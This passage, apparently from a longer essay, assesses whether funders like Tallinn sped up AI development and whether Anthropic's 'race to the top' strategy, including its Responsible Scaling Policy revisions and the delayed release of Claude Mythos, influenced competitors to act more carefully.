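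Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has defended some of the early acceleration. He argues that if researchers had held back while computers improved, somebody could later have scaled up suddenly and left society little time to adapt. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. The critic answers that buying more chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so starting early adds to the supply of hardware as well as using it up. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by quantitative estimates.

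### Anthropic and the rumour about Claude

Tallinn saw the danger of funding another competitor, which he called "proliferation" in his interview with Semafor. The word usually describes the spread of nuclear weapons, where each additional owner, even a careful one, makes an accident or misjudgement more likely.

Tallinn claims that Anthropic did not need his money, and points to other companies that former OpenAI staff started with venture capital. The critic at first doubted this but later accepted that Anthropic's founders could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. He still thought Anthropic might have lost much of its support if the whole AI safety movement, including potential employees, had refused to help. That seems right, but one investor could not have organised such a refusal by declining to invest.

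Bankman-Fried probably did more than Tallinn to speed Anthropic up. His company FTX invested $500 million in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and Hao writes that even in Silicon Valley investors did not pour money into ever larger models until after then. Google's $300 million for Anthropic came in early 2023. Without FTX's money, Anthropic might have spent much of a year with far fewer computers.

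The clearest sign that an extra competitor speeds up AI development is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. In Mallaby's account, OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar system. Mallaby writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT.

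If this is right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the rush, because OpenAI was reacting to what it feared Anthropic would do. A lab that is able to release a product can make its competitors hurry even if it holds the product back. OpenAI already had the model and needed revenue, so it might have released ChatGPT soon afterwards anyway, and the rumour may have brought the release forward by only weeks or months.

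The rumour is also a poor argument against Tallinn in particular. An Anthropic funded by venture capital firms would have worried OpenAI just as much, and might actually have released its chatbot first. When Tallinn's round closed, Anthropic said it expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". By April 2023 it was telling new investors it needed $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available. Tallinn and Moskovitz may have delayed that kind of promise by a year or two. On this evidence, their investments did little to add a competitor, and may have either sped up AI development or slowed it.

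Musk is more clearly responsible for xAI, which would almost certainly not exist without him. But he founded it after ChatGPT's release, when the largest technology companies were already competing to develop AI. His largest effect on the speed of AI development may now come from renting SpaceX's computers to Anthropic.

### Whether a careful laboratory improves the others

Anthropic's main defence of developing AI quickly despite its fears about the technology is that a responsible laboratory can make its competitors more responsible. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He defended it in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised the company's response to the backlash over its draft AI bill. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said the strategy works only if the company using it is among those with the most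 capable models.

The strategy's best example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards Anthropic needed in place before a model crossed each threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's against biological weapons. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such policies and say that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these policies.

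Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind before its competitors did, but may not have been the reason they followed. Before an international AI safety summit in Britain in late 2023, the hosts asked leading companies to set out such policies, which gave all of them a reason to write one. Anthropic had also been promoting the idea to the British and American governments, so it probably deserves some credit for the request. Anthropic therefore likely affected what its competitors publish and test.

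It was much less successful at getting anyone to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, arguing that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead. The promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that a clause in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, Karnofsky concedes that it had been easy to think the commitment was binding.

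Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that a company won't keep. The new version requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models and commits the company to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding reports.

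Amodei has described another way of influencing competitors. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much the practice mattered to them.

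Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast that AI leaders who acknowledge the danger find it easier to hire, because many good researchers take it seriously. He thinks Mark Zuckerberg had to pay billions for talent partly because he was dismissive of the danger. Researchers' preferences therefore give companies a reason to be careful, or at least to sound careful. Tallinn admits that it is hard to tell which leaders are sincere.

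Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that by racing towards superintelligence to lead by example, Anthropic gives its competitors a reason to race too. He thinks its standards are still far too low to justify this, and that a company in second or joint first place could set the same example. Recruits can tell a competitor why they chose Anthropic even if Anthropic's models aren't the best, though researchers may prefer to work where the best models are. If he is right about second place, Anthropic could move more slowly and keep most of its influence.

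### What happened after Anthropic held back Mythos

The delayed release of Claude Mythos tested whether other companies hold back when one does. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026. In April it gave Mythos to more than 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix security flaws in their own software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It made such models generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin quotes Amodei as saying that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

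There is little sign that the delay relieved the pressure on everyone else, as Tallinn had hoped. Axios reported in April that OpenAI and other companies were already working on models with similar abilities, and by October Anthropic itself said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay did give defenders some months to repair software before criminals could use the model. That benefit depended on Anthropic being ahead, because defenders would have had no warning if another company had built the first such model and released it at once.

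This was a small version of Hassabis's plan, with a lead of several months and one specific use for it. It is the best evidence that such a plan can work at all. But Anthropic only delayed the release of a finished model, and there is no evidence that it slowed the training of the next one.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the delay of Mythos to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, when the company advertised the model's power by explaining why it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in full about nine months later, and then built GPT-3. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, later co-founded Anthropic. The comparison is a little unfair, since Mythos could find serious flaws in real software, while the main fear about GPT-2 was that it would write spam and disinformation. Still, a company can gain publicity from a delay that it sincerely thinks is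 necessary.

Anthropic has now delayed training as well. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company moved the start of the next model's main training from November to January and asked other companies to do the same. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January, and that he wants the federal government to be able to impose pauses.

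It is too early to know whether any competitor will follow. A company with a lead of several months can pause for six weeks on its own and still be ahead. A longer pause would give Anthropic's competitors time to pass it, which is the problem that led it to abandon its promise in February.
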